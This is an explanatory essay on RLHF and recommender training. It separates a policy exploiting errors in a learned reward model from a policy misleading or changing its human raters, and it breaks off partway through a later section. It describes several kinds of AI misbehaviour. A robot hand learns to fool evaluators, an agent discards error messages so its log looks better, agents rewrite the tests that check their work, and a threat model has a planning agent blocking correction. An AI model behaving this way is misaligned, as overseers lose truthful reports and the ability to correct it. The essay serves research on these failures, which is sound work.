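# Gaming a learned model of the overseer versus manipulating the overseer

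## Overseers, learned models of them, and three scores

Developers train many AI systems on human judgement. A chatbot company trains its model to give answers that people prefer, and a video platform trains its feed to show clips that viewers keep watching. The system that learns to choose the answers or clips is called the policy. The people whose judgement should steer it, such as paid raters, chatbot users or video viewers, are called the overseer.

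In most such systems, the policy's reward comes from a learned model of the overseer rather than directly from the overseer. This model is fitted to records of what people said or did, and it predicts what they would say or do about something new. There are therefore two ways a policy can earn a high reward without doing well. In model exploitation, it produces outputs that the learned model overrates and that the overseer would rate lower if shown them afresh. In overseer manipulation, it wins the approval of the actual person by misleading or changing them. Both appear as rising reward in a training log, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

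### Why people rarely supply the reward themselves

Reinforcement learning (RL), the usual training method here, works by trial and error. The policy produces an output, the output receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. This takes a very large number of trials. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the present approach. It calls direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Its raters compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair. Even at that speed, they gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did, and a model fitted to their comparisons supplied the reward.

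Judging a page of text takes longer than judging a two-second clip. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a smaller contract for human comparisons as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with the data arriving in weekly batches and much of the early material thrown away. AI-generated labels now fill part of the need. According to the book, academic work finds them about as useful as human comparisons, but the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

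In recommender systems, by contrast, users' reactions are free to record, but every live trial of an untested policy exposes customers to its mistakes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, give this as the reason to learn from stored logs, since a very poor decision can lose a company a lot of money. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) makes a similar case for YouTube Music, where models of new users, learned from logged sessions, reduce the need for live tests.

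### From comparisons to a policy: RLHF

The standard procedure for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave its best-known early description in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned a pretrained language model on answers that people had written, which produced the starting model, written π₀ below.

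Contractors from a team of about 40 then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Developers ask for comparisons because people can usually tell which of two answers is better, even when they couldn't write a good one or score answers consistently. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so their judgements were noisy even before a model was trained on them.

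The learned model of the overseer, called a reward model in RLHF, takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, ties that number to the comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts r to maximize the probability of the raters' actual choices. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

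This procedure fits a model to raters' approval. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the procedure uses no ground-truth ratings of quality. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This assumption accounts for random mistakes but not for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, because a consistent mistake looks exactly like a preference in the data.

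In the last stage the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the RL algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. InstructGPT's developers used 31,000 prompts here and no human labels at all. They also added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the reward model's predictions deserve less trust the further the answers stray from the kind it was fitted on. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

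KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers y drawn from the policy π, of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

In words: draw answers from the current policy and average the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. An answer ten times as probable as it was under the starting model contributes log 10, or about 2.3. If the two models are identical, the divergence is zero. The full training objective is then

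maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the price of drift. (InstructGPT's version had one more term, which preserved performance on ordinary text.) The KL divergence that a training run reaches is also a common measure of optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training has pushed the policy towards a high score.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a 2026 course, derives:

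π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. With β at 0.5, if one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of e², roughly seven. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, while a small β concentrates it on the highest-scoring answers.

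The penalty has become less common since InstructGPT. Lambert notes that two language models from 2026, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, were trained with RL recipes that omit it. Those recipes train models to reason and use tools, and much of the reward for such work comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite, instead of a model of anyone's judgement. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to the trouble described below. When the goal is an answer that people like, there is often no such check.

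### From logs to a ranking: recommender systems

A recommender system has the same parts under other names. The platform logs which items it showed each user and how the user responded, such as by clicking, skipping or watching for forty seconds. Engineers fit a model to this log to predict how a user will react to an item. The policy then ranks items by the predicted reaction. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the state is information about the user, the action is the recommended item, and the reward is the user's clicks.

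The plainest version needs no reinforcement learning. When Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explained the central formula. Learned models estimate the probability of each kind of reaction, such as a like or a reply, and the score of a post is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + …

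The platform, now called X, released new code in January 2026. According to *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land), the new system uses an architecture taken from the language model Grok-1, and X's documentation still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

Other systems train a policy by RL. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* (2019) fits a model of clicking behaviour to logged data and trains the recommender partly on clicks sampled from that model, which in effect serves as a simulated user. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, used a learned reward model for its deployed recommender; the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) calls the reward the P-Score. *OneBar* (2026) reports that many generative recommenders like Kuaishou's train a reward model from behaviour logs, and proposes a way to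 avoid using one.

The one real difference from RLHF is that raters are asked which output is better, while viewers are asked nothing, so their behaviour has to stand in for their judgement. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone watching YouTube Shorts may sit through a clip out of enjoyment or passivity, and may leave early because they disliked it or because they quickly got what they wanted. Long videos also collect more watch time simply by being long. The paper calls the distance between such behaviour and the underlying preference the "measurement gap". It tries to narrow the gap with a model in which one part accounts for whatever the video's length, the session and the user's general habits would predict anyway, and the remainder is treated as evidence of preference. Clicks can be an even worse guide. *HGenPush* (2026), on push notifications,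 warns that training on clicks alone produces clickbait.

A feed also has a tighter feedback loop than a rating task, because the behaviour logged tomorrow comes from viewers who spent today watching what the policy chose.

### One program, three scores

Suppose a user asks for a program that finds the median of a list of numbers. The policy writes one that works for lists of odd length but gives wrong answers for lists of even length. A hurried rater tries it on 3, 1, 2, gets 2, and approves. A reward model fitted to many such raters' judgments then gives the program a high score.

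The program's output has three scores. The true score is how good the output really is, which is zero here because the program does not do the job. The human score is the overseer's rating given the time and information they actually have, averaged over raters. The model score is the learned model's rating, and it is the only one of the three that the training algorithm uses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines the same three quantities for an experiment on misled raters.

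Call the gap between the human score and the true score the human error, and the gap between the model score and the human score the model error. Then

model score = true quality + human error + model error

This holds by definition if all three scores use the same scale. The invented figures below use the share of raters who approve, from 0 to 1. A program that works has a true score of 1.

| Program | True quality | Human error | Model error | Model score |
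|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but tersely written | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong for even-length lists | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| Does not run, but has long, confident comments | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.8 | 0.9 |

All three programs earn the same reward, so training pushes equally hard towards each. The exact solution above shows this more generally. If we replace r with the sum, on the reward model's own scale, the exponential splits into three factors, one each for quality, human error and model error. A point of either error therefore multiplies an answer's probability by as much as a point of quality does, and the KL penalty restrains all three equally.

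Even if the model's errors average to zero over ordinary outputs, a search for the highest model score favours outputs with positive errors, and a harder search favours them more. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

Model exploitation depends on the model error. Nine in ten raters will reject the program that does not run if they see it, but the learned model overrates it. This happens because the model is too simple to reproduce the raters' judgement, or because it was trained on comparisons that were too few or too narrow. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert calls the first cause approximation error and the second estimation error.

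Overseer manipulation exploits the human error. If the same hurried raters see the faulty median program again, most of them will approve it again. Casper and colleagues trace errors of this kind to limited time and attention, an incomplete view of what the system did, and tasks that are too hard to judge. A policy can be rewarded for exploiting these errors without ever interacting with a rater, because a reward model that predicts approval well must also predict mistaken approval. More comparisons from the same raters would reduce the model error but not the human error.

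Manipulation takes two forms. Misleading the overseer means getting them to approve an output they would reject if they understood it, while their aims stay the same. Changing the overseer means altering their beliefs, preferences or habits so that they give more favourable feedback later.

The same distinction applies to a video feed, where the true score is the viewer's considered preference. Human error occurs when people click a clickbait title and regret it, and model error occurs when they immediately skip a clip that the user model predicted they would love.

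### What people mean by "reward hacking"

Much of the literature uses "reward hacking" for either failure or for both. Wen and colleagues apply it to the whole gap between the model score and the true score, which includes misled raters as well as exploited reward models. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on the successor to Kuaishou's system, uses the phrase more narrowly, describing the reward model as open to reward hacking. It recommends training on real users' feedback, which became available at scale once the system was fully deployed, on the grounds that such feedback directly reflects what users prefer. Taking the learned model out of the reward removes the model error. But if Chang and colleagues are right that behaviour is only a noisy measurement of preference, the human error remains, and the policy now trains on it directly. Lambert's *Lecture 9* uses the phrase in a third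 sense, for models that exploit automatic graders and test harnesses, where there may be no human judgement to model.

Since researchers also dispute which failure matters more, a term that covers both is poorly suited to that debate. From here on, "model exploitation" refers only to gains from the model error, and "overseer manipulation" only to gains from misleading or changing the person. "Reward hacking" appears only where a source uses it, with a note on which failure it refers to.

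## Exploiting errors in the learned model

A policy in training usually gets better and exploits its reward model at the same time, so a definition of model exploitation has to separate the two. Write e(y) for the model error on an output y, its model score minus its human score. If training turns the starting model π₀ into the policy π,

exploitation = average of e(y) under π − average of e(y) under π₀

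Exploitation of the learned model's errors is the part of the gain in model score that disappears when the overseer rates the new outputs afresh. If the model score rises by three points and fresh human ratings rise by two, one point of the gain is exploitation. The fresh ratings have to come from the same kind of people, with as much time and information as the people whose ratings trained the model. More careful raters would also catch human errors, so the figure would combine those with the model's errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader measure that also combines the two, the "proxy gap" between what developers want and the reward that training uses.

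A search for high scores is enough to produce exploitation in this sense, even if the policy has no intent to exploit the reward model and no representation of it.

### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-16 sampling. Even if the reward model's errors average to zero, the chosen answer will tend to be overrated, because overrating an answer makes it more likely to be chosen. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

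Jeunen and Goethals (2023), in *Pessimistic Decision-Making for Recommender Systems*, state it for a platform that shows each user the item with the highest estimated chance of a click. Let pᵢ be an item's true click probability, p̂ᵢ an unbiased estimate of it, and i* the item with the highest estimate. Then

average of (pᵢ* − p̂ᵢ*) ≤ 0

The platform gets fewer clicks than it predicted, even though none of the estimates leaned upwards beforehand.

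A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose true quality varies between answers with variance 1, human error with variance 0.25 and model error with variance 0.75, all three independent and normally distributed around zero. The model score is their sum, so it has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 16 answers has an expected model score of 2.50. When independent normal quantities add up to a high total, each contributes on average in proportion to its variance.

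| | Variance | Random answer | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.00 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.29 |
| Human error | 0.25 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Model error | 0.75 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.72 |
| Model score | 2.00 | 0 | 2.50 | 4.58 |

If the overseer rated the best-of-16 winner afresh, they would give it 1.56 on average, which is the sum of true quality and human error. The learned model's score is 0.94 higher because the winner exploits the model's errors.

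The true quality of the top-scoring answer keeps rising however many answers the policy writes. Quality accounts for half the variance in the model score, so it accounts for half of every gain in that score. Exploitation wastes some of the search here but never makes the top-scoring answer worse. This result assumes that the errors have the thin tails of a normal distribution and are independent of quality.

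### When harder optimisation lowers quality

In a variant of this example, one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that the reward model overrates by 50 points. A best-of-16 search almost never includes such an answer, but about 10% of best-of-1,000 searches do, as do 63% of best-of-10,000 searches. Any search that includes one selects it, and an answer selected for that phrase is little better than a random one. As the search grows from 1,000 to 10,000 answers, the winner's average true quality therefore falls from about 2.1 to 1.1, while its average model score rises from about 9 to 34.

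With a heavy-tailed error, there is always a bigger glitch further out. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty then gives no guarantee of protection. Their proof builds a policy that behaves like the starting model except that, a fraction c/t of the time, it produces an output scoring above t. This adds at least about c to the average score. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

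(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

where P is the probability under the starting model. With a normal tail, the logarithm grows roughly as t², so chasing ever more extreme outputs costs ever more. With a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, and the cost shrinks towards zero. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and take c as 10 and t as a million. The policy needs one such output in every 100,000 to raise its average score by ten points, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. The other 99,999 outputs are as good or bad as they were before training.

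By contrast, when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit, as long as quality itself has no ceiling (see the table above). They also note that the policies in their proof for heavy-tailed errors are only one family of high scorers, that ordinary training may never find them, and that a cap on the reward rules them out.

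Their tests suggest that the reward models of the time did not have this problem. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, with two open reward models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. They then searched for strings that the larger model overrated. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13, and it would gain only about 0.02 points.

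Yet policies trained on reward models like these get worse under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and quality are not independent. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed with variance 1. The model's error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one point of average quality, and is zero for all others. The reward model is unbiased at every level of quality. But an answer that scores 10 is far more likely to be a middling answer with a large error than a superb one with no error, so selecting for high scores can't push true quality more than one point above average.

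Errors that grow with distance from the training data can reverse progress, not just stall it. In a simple example, a trait x, such as how warmly an answer is phrased, varies among the starting model's answers with mean 0 and variance 1. Raters like some warmth but dislike too much, so the human score is x − x²/4. The reward model, fitted to answers near zero, has learned the straight line x. The two scores differ by at most a quarter of a point for answers within one point of zero. Under the exact solution to the training objective, a penalty of β moves the average of x to 1/β.

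| Penalty β | KL divergence | Gain in model score | Gain in human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 5 | −1.25 |

The policy in this example moves to where the reward model is extrapolating, although nothing in the example has a heavy tail. Wang and colleagues explain real systems the same way. Early in training, a high reward goes with real quality, but strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions that the training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score.

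Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, put the point as an inequality. For a reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes, they bound the average error by

C + L · Δ

Here C is a constant, Δ measures how far the policy's outputs have shifted since training began, and L limits how sharply the reward model's score can change between outputs. An upper bound only shows how large the error could become, so measuring the actual error requires human ratings of the optimised policy's outputs.

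### Raters who disagreed and a reward for apologies

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected such ratings in 2020 for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They fitted a reward model to human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then trained policies against it with different KL penalties, so that some moved much further from the starting model than others. People then compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With heavier optimisation, human preference fell below the reward model's predictions and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

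This is good evidence of model exploitation rather than manipulation of the raters, because misled raters would have kept approving of the outputs. These raters disliked them, so the high scores came from the learned model. The study used language models that are now very old, but later work found the same rise and fall, and it was regular enough to fit scaling laws to.

The same failure occurs in newer models. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to score answers containing apologies highly. The policy learned this pattern and kept apologising to get the reward until the training run collapsed. Some good answers do include an apology, for example after a user points out a mistake. A reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons can learn to reward the apology itself, and its data may not show what happens when every answer contains one. Huang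 and colleagues list other features that policies exploit in this way, including length, markdown formatting and emojis.

The apologies are a single case study, and calling them model exploitation assumes that raters would mark down needless apologies. That assumption seems safe for a policy whose training collapsed. If raters did prefer apologetic answers regardless of content, the reward model would have learned their preference correctly, and the error would be in the human score.

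### Virtual Taobao

A learned model of shoppers can fail in the same way. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) wanted to use reinforcement learning to improve product search on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. A shopper enters a query, the search engine ranks the products and shows a page, and the shopper buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. The engine's action is a list of numbers that determines the ranking, and its reward is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. The team built a simulated Taobao to avoid costly live trials.

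The team first ran a random ranking policy on part of the live site and logged about 400 million records. They used this log to train a generator of artificial shoppers, each with a search request. Standard methods kept producing the most common types of shopper, so they added terms to the training objective that rewarded variety and a realistic mix.

They then trained a model of how shoppers behave. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones, and rewarded the shopper model for sessions that the discriminator couldn't distinguish from real ones. At the same time, they trained an imitation of the search engine so that the simulated shoppers would respond plausibly to more than one ranking policy.

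The simulator's million artificial shoppers closely matched real ones in their mix of product categories and spending power, and their purchase rates varied between groups in much the same way. Simulators trained on successive parts of a day also followed the real rise and fall in purchases. But that last check used the same random policy that had produced the log, so it did not test whether the simulator would be accurate under a different policy.

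Training a new policy exposed the simulator to situations unlike those in its training data. Shi and colleagues report that a powerful RL algorithm can easily overfit Virtual Taobao, performing well with simulated shoppers but poorly with real ones. This is model exploitation, except that the model predicts purchases instead of ratings. The simulator was more accurate when the new policy resembled the old one, but that resemblance also limited how much the new policy could improve.

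A KL penalty would have been the natural remedy, but it requires knowing the policy that produced the data, and the team wanted a method that would work without this knowledge. They noticed that most logged actions were small, in the sense that the vector of ranking numbers had a small length, or norm, written ‖a‖. They therefore reduced the reward for large actions:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) / (1 + ρ · max{‖a‖ − μ, 0})

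Here r(s, a) is the original reward for action a in situation s, μ is the largest action size that escapes the penalty, and ρ sets how steeply the penalty rises. The team used ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01. A purchase after an action of size 0.01 or less keeps its full reward of 1. At size 0.51 the reward drops to about 0.67, and at size 1.01 to 0.5. The norm is a crude stand-in for unfamiliarity, so the penalty can miss small actions that are new and reduce the reward for large ones that are good.

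On the live site, the policy trained with the penalty led to more sales than the one trained without it, in both number and total value of goods. This shows that the penalty helped, but the test did not compare each policy's real sales with its simulated sales, so it does not show how much the simulator had overestimated sales for the policy trained without the penalty.

The team also tested the penalised policy against two rankers trained by supervised learning on the log. Shoppers bought something on 10.1% of the pages the policy ranked, against 9.6% and 9.8% for the other two, and revenue was more than 2% higher. Training in a simulator with exploitable errors still produced a better search engine, much as best-of-16 sampling improves true quality despite the optimiser's curse.

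Customers also change. The team trained policies in simulators built from one day's data and tested them in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. Performance dropped over time. When they built the first simulator with a simpler method that copied logged behaviour, the policy did worse than a random one in the simulator from a month later.

### Pessimism about rarely shown items

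Taobao's method penalised all actions of the same size equally. A more selective approach, called pessimism, lowers the predictions that are supported by little data. Recommender systems need this because the log depends on what the old policy showed. Some items were shown thousands of times and others only twice, and the estimates for the rarely shown items are the noisiest. Jeunen and Goethals point out that a single estimate that is far too high can spoil the recommendations, and that this becomes more likely as the catalogue grows and the old policy's choices become less random.

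They illustrate the problem with three items. The last column below adds a cautious estimate, calculated with a formula from *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2022).

| Item | Clicks / times shown | Raw click rate | Estimate with a 25% prior | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 2 | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| B | 3 / 7 | 43% | 36% | 0% |
| C | 33 / 93 | 35% | 35% | 23% |

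The raw rate favours A on the strength of one click. The next column assumes that a typical item gets clicks 25% of the time and lets the data shift that figure, which puts B narrowly ahead. Smith and Winkler proved that estimates of this kind remove the disappointment if the prior assumption is right. Jeunen and Goethals doubt that any real platform can know that it is, and argue that C is the safe choice. The lower bound picks C. For an item shown n times, it is

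clicks/n − √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted risk that the true rate lies below the bound, here 5%. (Negative values count as zero.) The square root is large for A and small for C, so an item can't win through lack of data.

Cief and colleagues apply the idea to whole ranked lists. They prove that, with high probability, the value lost by choosing the list with the highest lower bound is at most twice the uncertainty about the best list. This limit does not depend on the uncertainty about any other list, so thousands of obscure items with wild estimates barely weaken the guarantee. The guarantee is most useful when the old policy was already decent and showed the best items often.

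In their main experiments, on popular queries from the search engine Yandex, lower bounds beat raw estimates at almost every level of caution. Jeunen and Goethals also report consistent gains, which were largest when the log was small, the catalogue was large and the old policy was not very random. Both teams tested their methods on simulated clicks, so the results show how well pessimism reduces errors from noise when the other assumptions roughly hold.

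Pessimism works less well when the model has the wrong form. In another test, Cief and colleagues generated clicks by one set of rules and fitted a model that assumed another, and a competing method that made no such assumption did better. In Lambert's terms, pessimism reduces the damage from estimation error but does little about approximation error. A similar way to be pessimistic in RLHF is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree.

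Pessimism also stops a platform from finding out whether item A is good. Jeunen and Goethals note that systems that learn from live feedback usually favour uncertain items instead, because showing an overrated item soon corrects its estimate. Training on a fixed log doesn't provide this correction.

### Exploiting the model by planning

In all these cases, a policy drifted towards high scores through trial and error, and people could look at the results and fix the model. Some alignment researchers worry that an agent that plans could find an exploit without trying it first. Their argument assumes that the raters are perfect, that the developers keep retraining the reward model as the agent learns, and that the agent tries to maximise the reward model's score. Any failure therefore comes from the learned model, not from human error. The argument has five premises.

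1. Because human judgement is expensive, a learned model supplies the reward, and it is wrong about some situations unlike its training data.
2. Unfamiliar situations are so numerous that some of them probably score higher than anything people actually want. Image classifiers offer an analogy: when researchers adjust an image until a classifier is as sure as possible that it shows a dog, they get a strange pattern with a few dog-like features.
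3. A capable agent can predict the results of actions it has never taken, so it can work out how to reach one of these situations. In an extreme case, it could gain access to the reward model's weights and calculate what would score highest.
4. Raters can correct the score of an exploit only after they have seen it. The plan might do irreversible harm the first time the agent carries it out. It might also include stopping the correction, since a correction would lower the agent's score by the current model.
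5. Most of the strange situations that such a search would turn up are bad for people.

If all five premises hold, a single plan could be catastrophic even if every rater judged perfectly and every retraining run went well. The fourth premise distinguishes this case from the summaries and the apologies, where disappointed raters could still supply new labels.

The premise about unfamiliar situations is the least certain. A reward model good enough to train a highly capable agent might also generalise well enough to avoid scoring disastrous situations highly. It would have to do so across every situation the agent could bring about, which is much harder than resisting small changes to familiar inputs. Alternatively, the highest-scoring situations might be imperfect but close to what people want, just as the dog pattern looks more like a dog than random noise does. The agent would then do somewhat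 less good than it could have, but no great harm.

Developers could also penalise plans that lead to unfamiliar situations. People are fairly good at recognising that a situation is new, which is easier than judging how good it is. But some new situations are improvements, and an agent with a strong enough aversion to novelty might try to keep the world from changing. A KL penalty has a similar drawback, because one tight enough to be safe may leave the agent too limited to be useful. The researchers' best guess is that the problem is serious and needs deliberate work, at least for agents that can plan. They are much less sure about agents that can't, and they don't know whether better reward models would be enough or whether developers would have to stop training agents on learned rewards.

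The premise about planning has become easier to accept. Wang and colleagues write that current models can reason about how they are being evaluated, and their survey covers agents that rewrite the tests that check their work. But an agent can learn to tamper with tests by trial and error, so such cases don't show that it can find a disastrous exploit by thought alone.

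## Misleading the person who judges

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the team solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues for the evaluators.

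The learned model of the overseer may have worked perfectly here. It predicted that people would approve of what they saw, and they did. The trick misled the evaluators, but training did not change what they wanted. They had wanted the hand to hold the object all along, and would have rejected the trick if they had seen it from a second camera at the side.

Measuring how much a policy misleads people requires two ratings of the same outputs. One comes from the usual raters in the usual conditions, and the other from people with the same aims who have enough time and information to judge properly. If training raises the first rating by ten points and the second by two, the other eight points come from a change in the usual raters' errors. Some of that change may be harmless, because raters also underrate good work. For example, they may underrate a correct program that has no comments, and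 a policy that learns to explain its programs then gets approval it already deserved. A definition of misleading therefore has to separate overrating from underrating.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, make this separation in a mathematical theory of raters with incomplete information. An AI agent works on a computer, and the rater reads a log of the work. Several courses of events can produce the same log, so the rater has to guess which one occurred. In the theory, the rater considers every course of events s′ that could have produced the log and averages their true values G(s′), weighted by how likely each seems. The result is the apparent value of what actually happened, s:

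G_obs(s) = average of G(s′), over the rater's beliefs about what produced the log of s

Standard RLHF assumes raters see everything. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs exactly, apart from an arbitrary constant, and the policy then maximises it. The reward model has no error in this theory, so anything that goes wrong comes from human error.

Lang and colleagues split that error in two:

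E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The overestimation error E⁺ is how much better events look than they are, and the underestimation error E⁻ is how much worse they look. Comparing the trained policy with the truly best policy then reveals two failures.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its average apparent value are both higher than the best policy's. Such a policy looks better than the best one because the rater overrates it more.

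A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its average true value are both lower than the best policy's. It gives up true value to avoid looking bad. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it going through last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but the two have no time left to plan the next steps.

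If what happened fully determines the log, with no randomness, then, ties aside, any wrong policy that RLHF picks produces at least one of these failures. For any course of events, apparent value minus true value equals E⁺ − E⁻. The policy that RLHF picks has a higher apparent value than the best policy and a lower true value, so its average E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means that its average E⁺ is higher than the best policy's, which is deceptive inflation, or its average E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification, or both. Neither definition requires the policy to have any intent.

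### A hidden error message

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 point. CUDA adds 10 points if the installation succeeds, which happens half the time, and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also hide a failure by adding a few characters to the command so that it discards any error message. The penalty is then 6 points instead of 5, because people dislike hidden failures.

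If the installation fails and the agent has discarded the error, the log shows only that the drivers work, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing them. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 point and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so the rater values this log at −2. A failure that appears in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the error therefore improves the rating of a failed installation by two points.

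The last column of the table shows what happens if the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, RLHF trains the agent to discard errors, which is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5 points. At 90% suspicion, it trains the agent to log them. The switch happens when suspicion reaches 5/(5 + r), about 83% here, where r is the extra penalty for a hidden failure.

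More suspicious raters can cause the opposite failure, called overjustification. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only one time in ten, and suspicion is still 90%. The best policy is now to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but the rater values that log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors logged is worth −2.5, and the rater also values it at −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure proves to the rater that the agent isn't hiding one.

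Trusting raters can also be misled when successes aren't logged. In a second example, the default settings record only errors, so if the log doesn't mention a package, the agent may have installed it or never tried. If raters are 90% confident that the installation succeeded, the agent learns to skip it, and the raters overestimate the agent's work by 4.5 points.

All of this depends on the rater not knowing the policy. A rater who knew that the agent always discarded errors would treat a silent log as a sign of failure, and hiding errors would no longer improve the agent's rating. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value agree on average if the rater knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly. Real raters don't meet either condition, especially while training keeps changing the policy.

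A training algorithm could instead take the rater's limited view into account. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly. The algorithm found the best policy in three of four test cases, although they attributed one of those results to luck. In the fourth case, shown in the table at 50% suspicion, the agent still learned to discard errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have discarded an error, so the algorithm can't learn from any number of comparisons how much the rater values each kind of success separately. It might wrongly assign a very high value to successes with the errors switched off. With real raters, the algorithm would also need to know what people believe when they read a log, which is much harder than knowing what a simulated rater believes.

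### Three minutes to check an argument

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a policy better at misleading real people, using two tasks with known right answers. In the first, the policy gets a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chooses one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. The questions come from the QuALITY dataset, and several readers with no time limit had agreed on the answers. In the second task, from the APPS dataset, the policy writes a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counts as correct only if it passes all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

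The team trained policies with three rewards. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on earlier human verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots. For programming, they didn't have enough human ratings to fit a reward model, so they designed a substitute. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the substitute approved any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Its verdicts correlated with those of human raters at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between raters. True correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

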